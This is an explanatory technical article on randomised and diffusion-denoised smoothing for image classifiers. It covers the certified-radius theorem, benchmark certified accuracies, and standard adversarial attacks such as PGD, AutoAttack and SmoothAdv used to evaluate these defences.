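# Attacking randomised smoothing classifiers and their denoised base models

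## What are a smoothed classifier and its denoised base model?

Randomised smoothing is a method for making an image classifier's answers stable under small, malicious changes to its input. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. In denoised smoothing, a second model, the denoiser, cleans each noisy copy before it goes to the classifier. The denoiser and classifier together also work as a model without the vote. If thousands of passes take too much computation, a user can run that model just once.

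An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that a person would still give it the same label, but the classifier now gets it wrong. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest alteration the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, would let an attacker change one pixel by 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change of 8 levels to every value at once, which on a 32×32 colour image has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Results under the two norms are therefore hard to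 compare without converting the budgets.

Undefended classifiers fail at budgets well below these. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that modern classifiers have close to 0% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In *Beyond Classification* (2025), a standard gradient-based attack reduced one classifier's accuracy from 94.89% to zero.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how the output changes with each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example against a stand-in model whose weights they have, then submits it to the model they want to fool.

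### The vote

Take any classifier f and call it the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = argmax over classes c of P[f(x + δ) = c], with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here δ is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each pixel value, with standard deviation σ, the noise level. So g returns the class that f predicts most often for x plus random noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that if this class leads the others by enough, no change to x within a computable distance, called the certified radius, can change g's output.

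Nobody can compute that probability exactly when f is a neural network, so the defender takes a sample. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues runs N noisy copies of the input through f, counts the answers and applies a binomial test to the two most common classes. The test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this lopsided. If that probability is below a preset failure rate, the procedure returns the most common class. Otherwise it abstains. With a failure rate of 0.001, N = 100 and only two classes in play, it returns an answer for a 67–33 split but abstains for a 66–34 split.

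On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, their smoothed classifier at σ = 0.25 abstained on 12% of images with N = 100, on 4% with N = 1,000 and on 1% with N = 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, because the classifier was wrong on most of the images it stopped abstaining on. Using a small N therefore reduces plain accuracy only slightly.

### Why the base classifier must cope with noise

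The noise is much larger than the attack. A Gaussian noise image with d values has a length of about σ√d, so at σ = 0.25 each noisy copy of a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, is a distance of roughly 14 from the original, while the attacker's budget might be 0.5. A classifier trained only on clean images can therefore be excellent on x but useless on x + δ.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) smoothed a standard ImageNet network, a ResNet-50, without modifying it. At the noise setting suited to an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the smoothed classifier got 12% of images right with no attacker present. When the base classifier is wrong on most noisy copies of an image, voting makes its answer more consistent but cannot correct it.

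One remedy is to train f on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images at the same σ that the vote would later use, and a ResNet-50 trained this way reached 70% in Salman and colleagues' comparison. When Cohen and colleagues trained at one noise level and voted at another, certified accuracy fell, and it seemed to fall further when the training noise was too weak than when it was too strong.

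The other remedy leaves the classifier alone and puts a denoiser D in front of it, so that the base classifier becomes

f(x + δ) = standard classifier(D(x + δ)).

Salman and colleagues got 60% this way when they could compute gradients through the classifier while training the denoiser, and 56% when they could not. They trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, either to reproduce the clean image pixel by pixel or to preserve the label the classifier gave it. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, training to preserve the label worked better.

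They intend the denoiser to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender has just added, not the attacker's perturbation, which also goes into the denoiser.

Noise training and denoising remain the two main approaches. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) divide earlier work this way in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* and build their own system on denoising.

### Diffusion denoised smoothing, step by step

Carlini and colleagues dropped the custom denoiser and used an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns by removing noise. During training, such a model receives mixtures of the form

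x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z,

where x is a clean image, z is Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and α depends on the timestep t. Early timesteps have α near 1 and little noise; late ones have α near 0 and little image. The network gets x_t together with t and learns to predict z. Turning it into a denoiser for smoothing takes five steps.

1. Find the timestep. Smoothing adds noise of variance σ² to an image at full strength, whereas the diffusion model's training images are shrunk by √α. Shrinking the noisy copy by the same factor leaves noise of variance ασ², which has to equal 1 − α. Hence σ² = (1 − α)/α, or α = 1/(1 + σ²), and the defender picks the timestep whose α comes closest.
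2. Add noise to x and multiply the result by √α.
3. Run the network once at that timestep to get a noise estimate ẑ, subtract √(1 − α) · ẑ, and divide by √α. The result is an estimate of the clean image.
4. Give that estimate to a standard classifier and record the class.
5. Repeat with fresh noise N times, count the classes, and return the winner or abstain.

Diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1, so a noise level of σ = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale must be doubled to 0.5 for the network. That gives α = 0.8, a scaling factor of about 0.894, and noise of about 0.447 in the scaled image. *Stimulating Diffusion Model for Image Denoising via Adaptive Embedding and Ensembling* (2023) uses the same doubling to convert noise of 50 brightness levels to 2 × 50/255 ≈ 0.392, which corresponds to timestep 115.

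Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, rearrange the third step into a form that is easier to reason about. Since √(1 − α)/√α is just σ, measured on the network's own pixel scale, the denoised image is

x̂ = x + σ(z − ẑ).

The classifier receives the clean image plus σ times the error in the noise estimate. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew steadily with σ. A standard classifier is therefore working on images somewhat unlike its training data, and some classifiers handle this better than others. Carlini and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images, though it is then no longer quite an off-the-shelf model.

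The denoised base model uses a single denoising step, whereas diffusion models normally generate images over hundreds of steps. Each ordinary step estimates the clean image, blends the estimate with the current noisy image, and adds a little fresh noise. This gives sharper results when generating an image from scratch, but it works less well for recovering a particular image x, because the network has all the available information about x at the first step and fresh noise can only remove some of it. Carlini and colleagues show examples at σ = 1.0 in which one step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, while the full process gives a sharp image of something else. Standard classifiers were more accurate on the one-step images.

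The number of steps is probably not the cause, though. The same paper tests a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise along the way, and it beat one-shot denoising at every noise level. With a vision transformer as the classifier, the gain was small, from 84.9% to 86.1% at σ = 0.25 and from 50.8% to 54.0% at σ = 1.0. With a weaker convolutional network, the gain was large at σ = 1.0, from 35.8% to 53.8%. But the sampler runs the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy instead of once, which is hard to justify when each image needs thousands of copies. Sun and colleagues still denoise in a single step.

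### Four objects under two names

An attacker could reasonably target four things in a denoised smoothing system, and papers often fail to distinguish them. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies without an attack, from Carlini and colleagues, who used the same vision transformer throughout.

| Object | What runs | Same answer every time? | Accuracy at σ = 0.25 / 0.5 / 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | Classifier alone, on x | Yes | 97.9% (no σ involved) |
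| Clean pass | Denoiser and classifier, on x | Yes | Not measured |
| Noisy pass | Denoiser and classifier, on x + δ | No | 84.9% / 71.6% / 50.8% |
| Vote of N | N noisy passes, commonest class | Nearly always, for large N | 88.1% / 77.0% / 49.5% |

A vote over many noisy copies of an image can be more accurate than a single noisy pass when errors vary from copy to copy. If the right class wins 60% of the noisy passes on an image, a single pass is wrong 40% of the time, but a large vote is almost always right. Voting lowers accuracy if the right class wins only 40% of the passes against a single rival, because a large vote is then almost always wrong.

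Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, describe how a smoothed classifier's vote can be confident but wrong. The denoiser may rely on a cue such as the background and turn most noisy copies into images of the same wrong class.

The apparent reversal at σ = 1.0 is weak evidence of a real one. The two figures come from separate experiments, and the 49.5% counts only images on which the right class is shown to get more than half the votes, which is stricter than requiring it to get the most votes. Noisy passes at σ = 1.0 scored 44.8% in another test by Carlini and colleagues, which used a diffusion model they had trained themselves.

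The term "base model" is ambiguous. Salman and colleagues say explicitly that they smooth the combination of denoiser and classifier, "not the old pretrained classifier". Hedayatnia and colleagues use "base classifier" for the part behind the denoiser. Carlini and colleagues use "base classifier" in both senses, and Sun and colleagues do the same with "base model". Even if the term always meant the combination, which is the denoised base classifier proper, an attack on "the base model" could still mean an attack on either a clean pass or a noisy pass.

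*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) compares training on three kinds of adversarial examples: those built against the base classifier, those built the same way but with Gaussian noise added afterwards, and those built against the smoothed classifier. Training on the third kind gave the most robust smoothed classifiers overall.

Unlike the other passes, the clean pass gives the denoiser an image without the noise that the timestep implies. Setting z to zero in the formula above gives x̂ = x − σẑ, so the denoiser subtracts whatever noise the network predicts, even though the image has none. If the prediction were zero everywhere, the clean pass would be the same as the standard classifier. But every training image at that timestep carried noise of a fixed strength, and the network was never trained to predict zero. *Score Distillation via Reparametrized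 DDIM* (2024) says more generally that a diffusion model's predictions become unreliable on inputs unlike its training images at that timestep. In work on image restoration, *Beyond Fixed Inference* (2026) lists oversmoothing, lost detail and spurious texture as the likely symptoms of a noise mismatch.

It is less clear how much this hurts classification. The closest evidence from Carlini and colleagues concerns denoisers trained at a single noise level. One trained at σ = 0.5 gave 60.1% accuracy on images with that much noise but 14.5% on images with half as much, so less noise than expected can greatly reduce accuracy. A full diffusion model is trained on every noise level and may well do better, but it still receives a timestep that does not match the image's noise level. A user could avoid the mismatch by setting the timestep close to zero, but the denoiser would then do almost nothing,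 and the model would differ from the one used in the smoothed classifier's vote. Any report that a "base model" is robust or fragile therefore needs to give the timestep.

### One picture through all four

Salman, in *Denoised smoothing*, a blog post for Microsoft Research, illustrates the method with a photograph of an elephant.

The standard classifier gets the unaltered photograph and returns "elephant". In a clean pass, the denoiser first subtracts noise that it mistakenly estimates is there, so the classifier gets a probably slightly blurred version. It probably still returns "elephant", and its answer is the same on every run. In a noisy pass, Gaussian noise first obscures the photograph and the denoiser reconstructs what it can, so the answer depends on the noise drawn. In the illustration, the classifier labels four of six denoised copies "elephant" and two "cup", so the majority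 vote is "elephant". Without the denoiser, the counts are reversed and the vote is "cup".

Six copies are enough for a diagram but not for the procedure itself. At a failure rate of 0.001, the binomial test would abstain even if all six votes agreed, because six flips of a fair coin have a 1 in 32 chance of all landing the same way. The test needs at least eleven copies to return a class, and with exactly eleven, all of them must agree.

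An attacker might alter the photograph to get the answer "cup". The attacker only has to change the result of one fixed calculation in the clean pass. An attack on a noisy pass may succeed on some draws of the noise and fail on others. An attack on the vote has to make "cup" the most common answer across all the noise the defender might draw. That sounds much harder, although the attacker can average over noise too.

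How do the vote and the single-pass model compare when an attacker who knows the design attacks each directly, and to what extent do adversarial examples made for one also fool the other? The two share every weight, which suggests that they should share weaknesses. But *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) assumes that examples made against an unsmoothed classifier overfit to it more than examples made against a smoothed one. If so, transfer could be better in one direction than in the other.

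According to *LipNeXt* (2026), a smoothing certificate takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image. The remaining question is whether the extra passes add robustness that survives a strong attack, or whether one pass through the same denoiser and classifier would have held up nearly as well.

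## Does the certificate cover the base model?

The smoothed classifier comes with a proof that small changes to the input cannot alter its vote. The proof works for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a standard classifier, but it does not guarantee that the base classifier itself is robust when run without added noise. For a single pass with noise added, the proof does give a guarantee, though a weaker one than for the vote.

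### The theorem

Suppose the base classifier f returns class A on a share p_A of all noisy copies of x, and returns the runner-up, class B, on a share p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier g returns A for every input within ℓ2 distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the noise level, and Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

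R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

If A's share rises to 0.99 and B's falls to 0.01, R grows to 1.16. More noise also increases R if the shares stay the same, but they rarely do, because noisier images are harder to classify.

The proof starts from the fact that an attacker who adds a change v to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies from x to x + v. If v is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and A's share cannot change much. To find out how much it can change, take the case of two classes and look for the worst possible f. The defender knows only that f returns A on a share p_A of the old cloud. The worst f returns A on the points that the move makes least likely, and those are the points lying furthest back against the direction of v. It therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to v, with A behind it and B in front. Cohen and colleagues show that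 no other arrangement is worse, using an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. For this f, A's share after the move is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖v‖/σ),

where ‖v‖ is the ℓ2 length of the change. The share stays above one half as long as ‖v‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which with two classes is the same as R. In the worked case, a change of length 0.3 cannot take A's share below 75%, and a change of length 0.5 cannot take it below 61%.

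Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight. For any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B has a vote that flips, so nobody could certify a larger radius from those two numbers alone. A particular network's vote may well stay the same beyond R, because its decision boundary need not be flat and perpendicular to the change. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, try to narrow this gap between proved and observed robustness by adding an assumption about how fast the base classifier's outputs can change.

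The certificate does cover the base classifier in one simple case, when f is a two-class linear classifier. The boundary of f is then flat, g is identical to f, and R is exactly the distance from x to the boundary. Neural networks are not linear, so this does not extend to a denoiser and an image classifier.

### Certified accuracy on image benchmarks

Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that diffusion denoised smoothing had a certified accuracy of 71.1% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. They tested 1,000 images with 10,000 noisy passes each. The best earlier method in their comparison had reached 57%, and the custom denoisers of Salman and colleagues had reached 33%. The advantage disappeared at large radii. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 13.1%, while the best earlier method had reached 23.4%.

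The table gives ImageNet certified accuracies, in per cent, at four ℓ2 radii.

| Smoothed classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained network, Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| Off-the-shelf diffusion denoiser and classifier, Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| The same method, rerun by Hedayatnia and colleagues | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 |
| The rerun with a fine-tuned classifier | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 |
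| Classifier trained on the denoiser's worst errors, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 |
| Noise level chosen for each image, Sun and colleagues | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues reported 74% in 2025, which appears to be the highest recent figure at radius 0.5. For each training image, they draw noise, adjust it by a gradient step to increase the classifier's loss, denoise the noisy image and train the classifier on the output. This teaches it to handle the denoiser's more damaging mistakes.

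It is doubtful that 74% is an advance on 71.1%. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the margin of error is about 9 points either way. They also used a smaller classifier and only two noise levels, 0.5 and 1.0. Carlini and colleagues chose the best of three levels, including 0.25, which suits small radii. The rerun of the older method under the new conditions is a fairer comparison, and in it the new training gained 6 points (six images) over ordinary fine-tuning at radius 0.5 and 7 points at radius 1.5.

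On CIFAR-10, the method with the highest certified accuracy depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues reached 65.5% with a fine-tuned vision transformer, while Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 62.8% with a much older type of network. At 1.0, the older network did better, with 46.6% compared with 35.5% for the transformer.

Sun and colleagues address the trade-off between certifying images at small radii and at large ones. When they ran the off-the-shelf method on CIFAR-10 with noise level σ = 0.25, they certified 57% of images at radius 0.5 but none at 1.0. With σ = 1.0, they certified only 32% at radius 0.5 but 19% at 1.0. They therefore use one smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image and a second to classify the image at that level. The certified radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, because the choice of noise level must also stay the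 same throughout the certified region.

The gains are less clear on ImageNet. In the same paper, the off-the-shelf method with σ fixed at 0.5 certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at the first three radii in the table, more than the adaptive system at each. The adaptive system does better only at a radius of 2.0, where the fixed method certifies nothing with σ = 0.5. With σ = 1.0, the fixed method certifies 24% at that radius, again more than the adaptive system.

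All these figures describe votes. None of them is a lower bound on the accuracy of a clean pass under attack.

### Why the clean pass is not covered

The theorem uses only two facts about f, p_A and p_B, and both are averages over the noise. Two base classifiers can have the same averages but behave differently on a particular input.

Suppose a one-dimensional input x is classified correctly by f, which is wrong only between x + 0.01 and x + 0.03. An attacker can then fool the clean pass by adding 0.02 to x. With σ = 0.5, noise moves x into that gap only about 1.6% of the time, so p_A is about 0.984 and R is about 1.07. The vote is therefore provably stable against changes more than fifty times larger than the one that fools f.

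The base model f can also be robust at an input x where the smoothed classifier is wrong. Suppose x has 3,072 values, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and σ = 0.25. Let f return the right class for everything within ℓ2 distance 1 of x, and a single wrong class for everything further away. No attack with a budget below 1 can fool the clean pass. But the noise has a typical length of about 13.9, which varies by only about 0.2 between draws, so practically every noisy copy falls where f is wrong, and the vote returns the wrong class without any attack. If 10,000 noisy passes all return that class, the standard procedure certifies it out to a radius of about 0.80.

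If we swap the two regions, so that f is wrong within distance 1 of x and correct everywhere farther away, the vote is correct and has a certificate, but the clean pass misclassifies even the unaltered image. This can happen because noisy copies of an image lie so far from it that the noisy passes almost never test f on the inputs a clean pass receives.

Nobody would train a network to behave like these examples. A real denoiser and classifier probably treat neighbouring images similarly, so a high p_A is some evidence that the clean pass is sound too. Delattre and colleagues report that classifiers trained with noise or built on diffusion models tend to be locally Lipschitz, meaning their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input within a small region.

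A proved limit of this kind would give the clean pass its own certificate, but a useful limit is hard to compute. Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and the easy estimate, the product of the layers' limits, can be far too large to be useful. *LipNeXt* belongs to a line of work that designs networks around such limits, so that the certificate applies to the network itself and involves no random sampling. Off-the-shelf denoisers and classifiers are not designed this way.

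The theorem gives the denoised base classifier some protection if the user runs it once with fresh noise. The probability that one noisy pass on x + v returns A is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖v‖/σ). In the worked case with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, an attacker limited to ‖v‖ ≤ 0.3 cannot reduce that probability below 75%. Calculating this bound requires an estimate of p_A, which takes many passes, and the bound applies only if the attacker chooses v before the defender draws the noise. If the attacker knows the draw in advance, the noisy pass becomes one fixed calculation, and the theorem protects it no better than a clean pass.

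### From the ideal vote to a sampled one

The theorem concerns the exact shares p_A and p_B, which the defender can only estimate. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues uses a first batch of noisy copies, usually 100, to guess the winning class. It then draws a new, much larger batch to calculate a lower bound on p_A, and it takes p_B to be at most 1 − p_A. If the lower bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the lower bound in place of p_A. Otherwise it abstains. The failure rate, usually set to 0.1%, is the maximum chance that the procedure returns a radius within which the ideal vote can change.

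*LipNeXt* argues that even this risk makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses that need an absolute guarantee. The risk matters much less when comparing models on a benchmark. Cohen and colleagues found that correcting for these errors made a negligible difference to their estimate of certified accuracy.

Sampling also limits the size of the certified radius. Even if all N noisy passes agree, the defender can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/N). For N = 10,000 that is about 0.9993, which gives a maximum radius of about 3.2σ. This is why the off-the-shelf method certified nothing at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.25, or at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5. Reaching 4σ takes on the order of 100,000 passes.

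Setting p_B to 1 − p_A is simple but too conservative when there are many classes. If the top class has 45% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the theorem gives a radius of 0.36σ, but the procedure abstains because the top class has less than half. The defender can avoid this by estimating each class separately, but then has to divide the permitted failure rate among the estimates for all the classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. Delattre and colleagues show that some earlier work divided the rate incorrectly, which made its certificates less reliable than it claimed. They reduce the number of estimates by grouping the unlikely classes.

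When the system is in use, the defender usually takes a smaller vote that may abstain. An attacker can stay inside the certified radius and still move the image until the two leading classes are nearly tied, which can make the system abstain most of the time even though the ideal vote would still be correct. A certificate that required a minimum winning margin would prevent this, but its radius would be smaller.

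Seemingly harmless changes to the voting rule can make the radius formula wrong. For example, a defender might discard noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, give a one-dimensional example with σ = 1. Noisy values below −1 count as votes for class 0, values above 1 count as votes for class 1, and the system discards the rest. For an input at −0.1, class 0 wins 57.6% of the remaining votes. The formula then gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at zero, only 0.1 away.

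The formula fails here because it requires shares of all the noisy copies, but the system computes shares of only the copies it keeps, and the proportion it keeps changes as the input moves. If the defender counts the discarded copies in the total, the formula gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found real label changes inside the supposedly safe radii of AuditVotes, a published filter. Denoising does not cause this problem because it processes every noisy copy the same way and discards none.

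### Other kinds of change

The certificate is for the ℓ2 norm and becomes weak when converted to ℓ∞. Changing each of d pixel values by up to ε can produce an ℓ2 change of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 protects against changes of up to about a third of one brightness level in each value.

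Covering the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a 224×224 colour image would require a certified ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. With 10,000 noisy passes the maximum radius is 3.2σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.8, almost four times the full range from black to white. On CIFAR-10 the same budget requires a radius of 1.74, which is possible in principle, but the fine-tuned system of Sun and colleagues certified only 8.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75.

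A different kind of noise would not help much. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that if a noise distribution guarantees a fixed ℓ∞ radius for all base classifiers, its variance in at least 99% of pixel values must grow in proportion to the total number of pixel values. On large enough images, the noise therefore obscures the picture. Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do without using further facts about f. The proof does not rule out a better certificate for a particular network.

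### Is a certified answer a secure one?

A certificate gives a distance within which an image can change without changing the class the vote returns. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certification does not yet amount to security, because a certificate does not establish that the class is correct or that nobody has tampered with the image. Their example is a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 whatever the input, so every image gets a worthless certificate.

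Cullen and colleagues warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where adversarial examples cannot be, and can search elsewhere. They also worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" may decide they need no other protection. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues present GhostCert, an attack that makes hard-to-see changes to the important parts of an image until the vote returns a wrong class with a large certified radius, often as large as the original image's. The certificates remain valid because the vote is stable around the altered image. Of the three systems they tested, the one with a diffusion denoiser resisted the attack best.

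These are good reasons not to treat a certificate on an incoming image as a sign that the image is genuine. They are much weaker objections to using certified accuracy as a benchmark, because the tester knows the correct labels and counts only images that the vote classifies correctly. Cullen and colleagues accept that in this setting the certificate does concern the distance to an adversarial example.

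A certificate can be useful even when the defender does not know the right label. If the certified radius around an incoming image is larger than the attacker's budget, the original image must lie within that radius, so the vote would have given it the same class. If that class is wrong, the attacker did not cause the error. GhostCert does not contradict this, because its changes have to exceed the budget that the certificates cover. The original and altered images are certified for different classes, so their certified regions cannot overlap, and the attacker must have moved the image by at least the sum of the two radii.

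The certificate also shows that, apart from the small sampling error, no attack with an ℓ2 budget below 0.5 can reduce the accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' ideal vote below 71.1% on the images they tested, even if the attacker knows every weight. A failed attack could not show this, because a stronger one might succeed.

The clean pass has no such lower bound, so the evidence comes from attacks, each of which gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. If an attack lowers the clean pass's accuracy below the vote's certified accuracy, at the same budget and on the same images, the vote is more robust in that setting, and no later attack can reverse that. If the clean pass stays above the certified figure, the comparison remains open, because the vote may be more robust than its certificate shows and the clean pass may be less robust than the attacks have revealed.

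## How is each model attacked?

An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, and a weak attack gives a loose one. A fair comparison between the vote and the clean pass therefore needs an attack suited to each. The attacker can't try every altered image x′ within the budget, so the attacker picks a loss, a number that rises as the model becomes less sure of the right class, and follows its gradient uphill. For a clean pass, the attacker can compute this gradient exactly. The vote count has no useful gradient, so the attacker has to replace it with a smoother function and estimate that function's gradient by sampling.

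### Projected gradient descent on a clean pass

In a clean pass, the denoiser and the classifier are both differentiable, so the attacker can treat them as one network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends this for simpler preprocessing steps such as cropping and rescaling, which give no protection once the attacker includes them in the calculation.

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the notation of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, each step is

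x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾)),

where L is the loss, η is the step size and P moves the result to the nearest image the attacker may use. Against a denoised base classifier, the attack runs as follows.

1. Start at x or at a random point within the budget.
2. Run the denoiser on the current image, at the timestep the defender uses, and give its output to the classifier. Compute the loss. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives the right class.
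3. Work backwards through the classifier and then through the denoiser to find how the loss changes with each pixel value.
4. Take a step that increases the loss. Under the ℓ2 norm, rescale the gradient to length η and add it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, move every value up or down by η, depending on the sign of its gradient.
5. If the total change is now over budget, cut it back. An ℓ2 change of length 0.6 with a budget of 0.5 shrinks by a factor of 5/6. Under ℓ∞, clip the change to each value separately. Keep all pixel values between black and white.
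6. Repeat from step 2, usually for tens or hundreds of steps.

Backpropagating through the denoiser matters because it directs the attacker towards changes that the denoiser doesn't remove. In a clean pass, the denoised image is x − σẑ, where ẑ is the network's noise estimate. Adding a small change v to the image changes the output by v − σJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of ẑ. If σJv is close to v, the denoiser removes most of the change before it reaches the classifier.

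### AutoAttack

PGD can fail even on a deterministic model. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levelled off after a few steps. Very small steps delayed this but gave no better results.

The cross-entropy loss causes a different failure. Its gradient shrinks as p approaches 1, and on a very confident classifier it can round to exactly zero. The attacker then has no direction to follow, although there may be an adversarial example nearby. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities, were so large that they masked the gradient, which was zero for almost every pixel value. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, every classification stayed the same, but PGD became much more effective.

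Their remedy for the first problem is Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and stops at set checkpoints to review its progress. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best image so far. For the second problem they propose a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

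DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, the maximum is over all other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 10, 7 and 2 and the correct class has logit 10, the loss is −3/8. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the loss, so a defence can't block the attack just by scaling up its logits.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Across 43 models, the fixed-step version of PGD that was most often the strongest reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with the new loss. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00% and 48.53%, respectively.

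AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the new loss, run against nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, an older white-box attack, also run against nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack limited to 5,000 queries.

The white-box attacks take 100 steps per run. The nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet.

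Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They present it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It can be applied to a clean pass without modification because the denoiser acts as extra layers of the classifier.

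### A loss for the vote

If the attacker changes the image very slightly, the votes on a given set of noisy copies almost always stay the same, so the gradient of the vote count is zero and gives no information about which copies' votes are close to switching.

Salman, Yang and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, replaced the votes with probabilities. Their attack, SmoothAdv, takes the probability F(x′ + δ)_y that the base classifier gives the right class y on each noisy copy, averages it over the noise, and maximises

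−log E[F(x′ + δ)_y].

Cohen and colleagues had earlier used a loss that looks almost the same but takes the logarithm before averaging:

E[−log F(x′ + δ)_y].

This "average loss" is large when the base classifier does badly on individual noisy copies, whereas the SmoothAdv loss is large when the smoothed classifier gives the right class a low probability overall, which is closer to what the attacker wants. Salman, Yang and colleagues report that Cohen and colleagues found attacks on the average loss ineffective.

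An example with two noisy copies shows why the order matters. Suppose the right class has probability p₁ = 0.9 on one copy and p₂ = 0.01 on the other. The gradient of the SmoothAdv loss is

−(∇p₁ + ∇p₂)/(p₁ + p₂) ≈ −1.1∇p₁ − 1.1∇p₂,

and the gradient of the average loss is

−∇p₁/(2p₁) − ∇p₂/(2p₂) ≈ −0.56∇p₁ − 50∇p₂.

SmoothAdv gives the gradients of p₁ and p₂ equal weight. The average loss weights them 1 to 90, so it directs the attack mainly at a copy that the classifier already gets wrong. Reducing p₂ from 0.01 to 0.001 wins the attacker no votes, but it adds 1.15 to the average loss and only 0.01 to the SmoothAdv loss. Reducing p₁ from 0.9 to 0.4 could win a vote, and it adds 0.41 to the average loss and 0.80 to the SmoothAdv loss.

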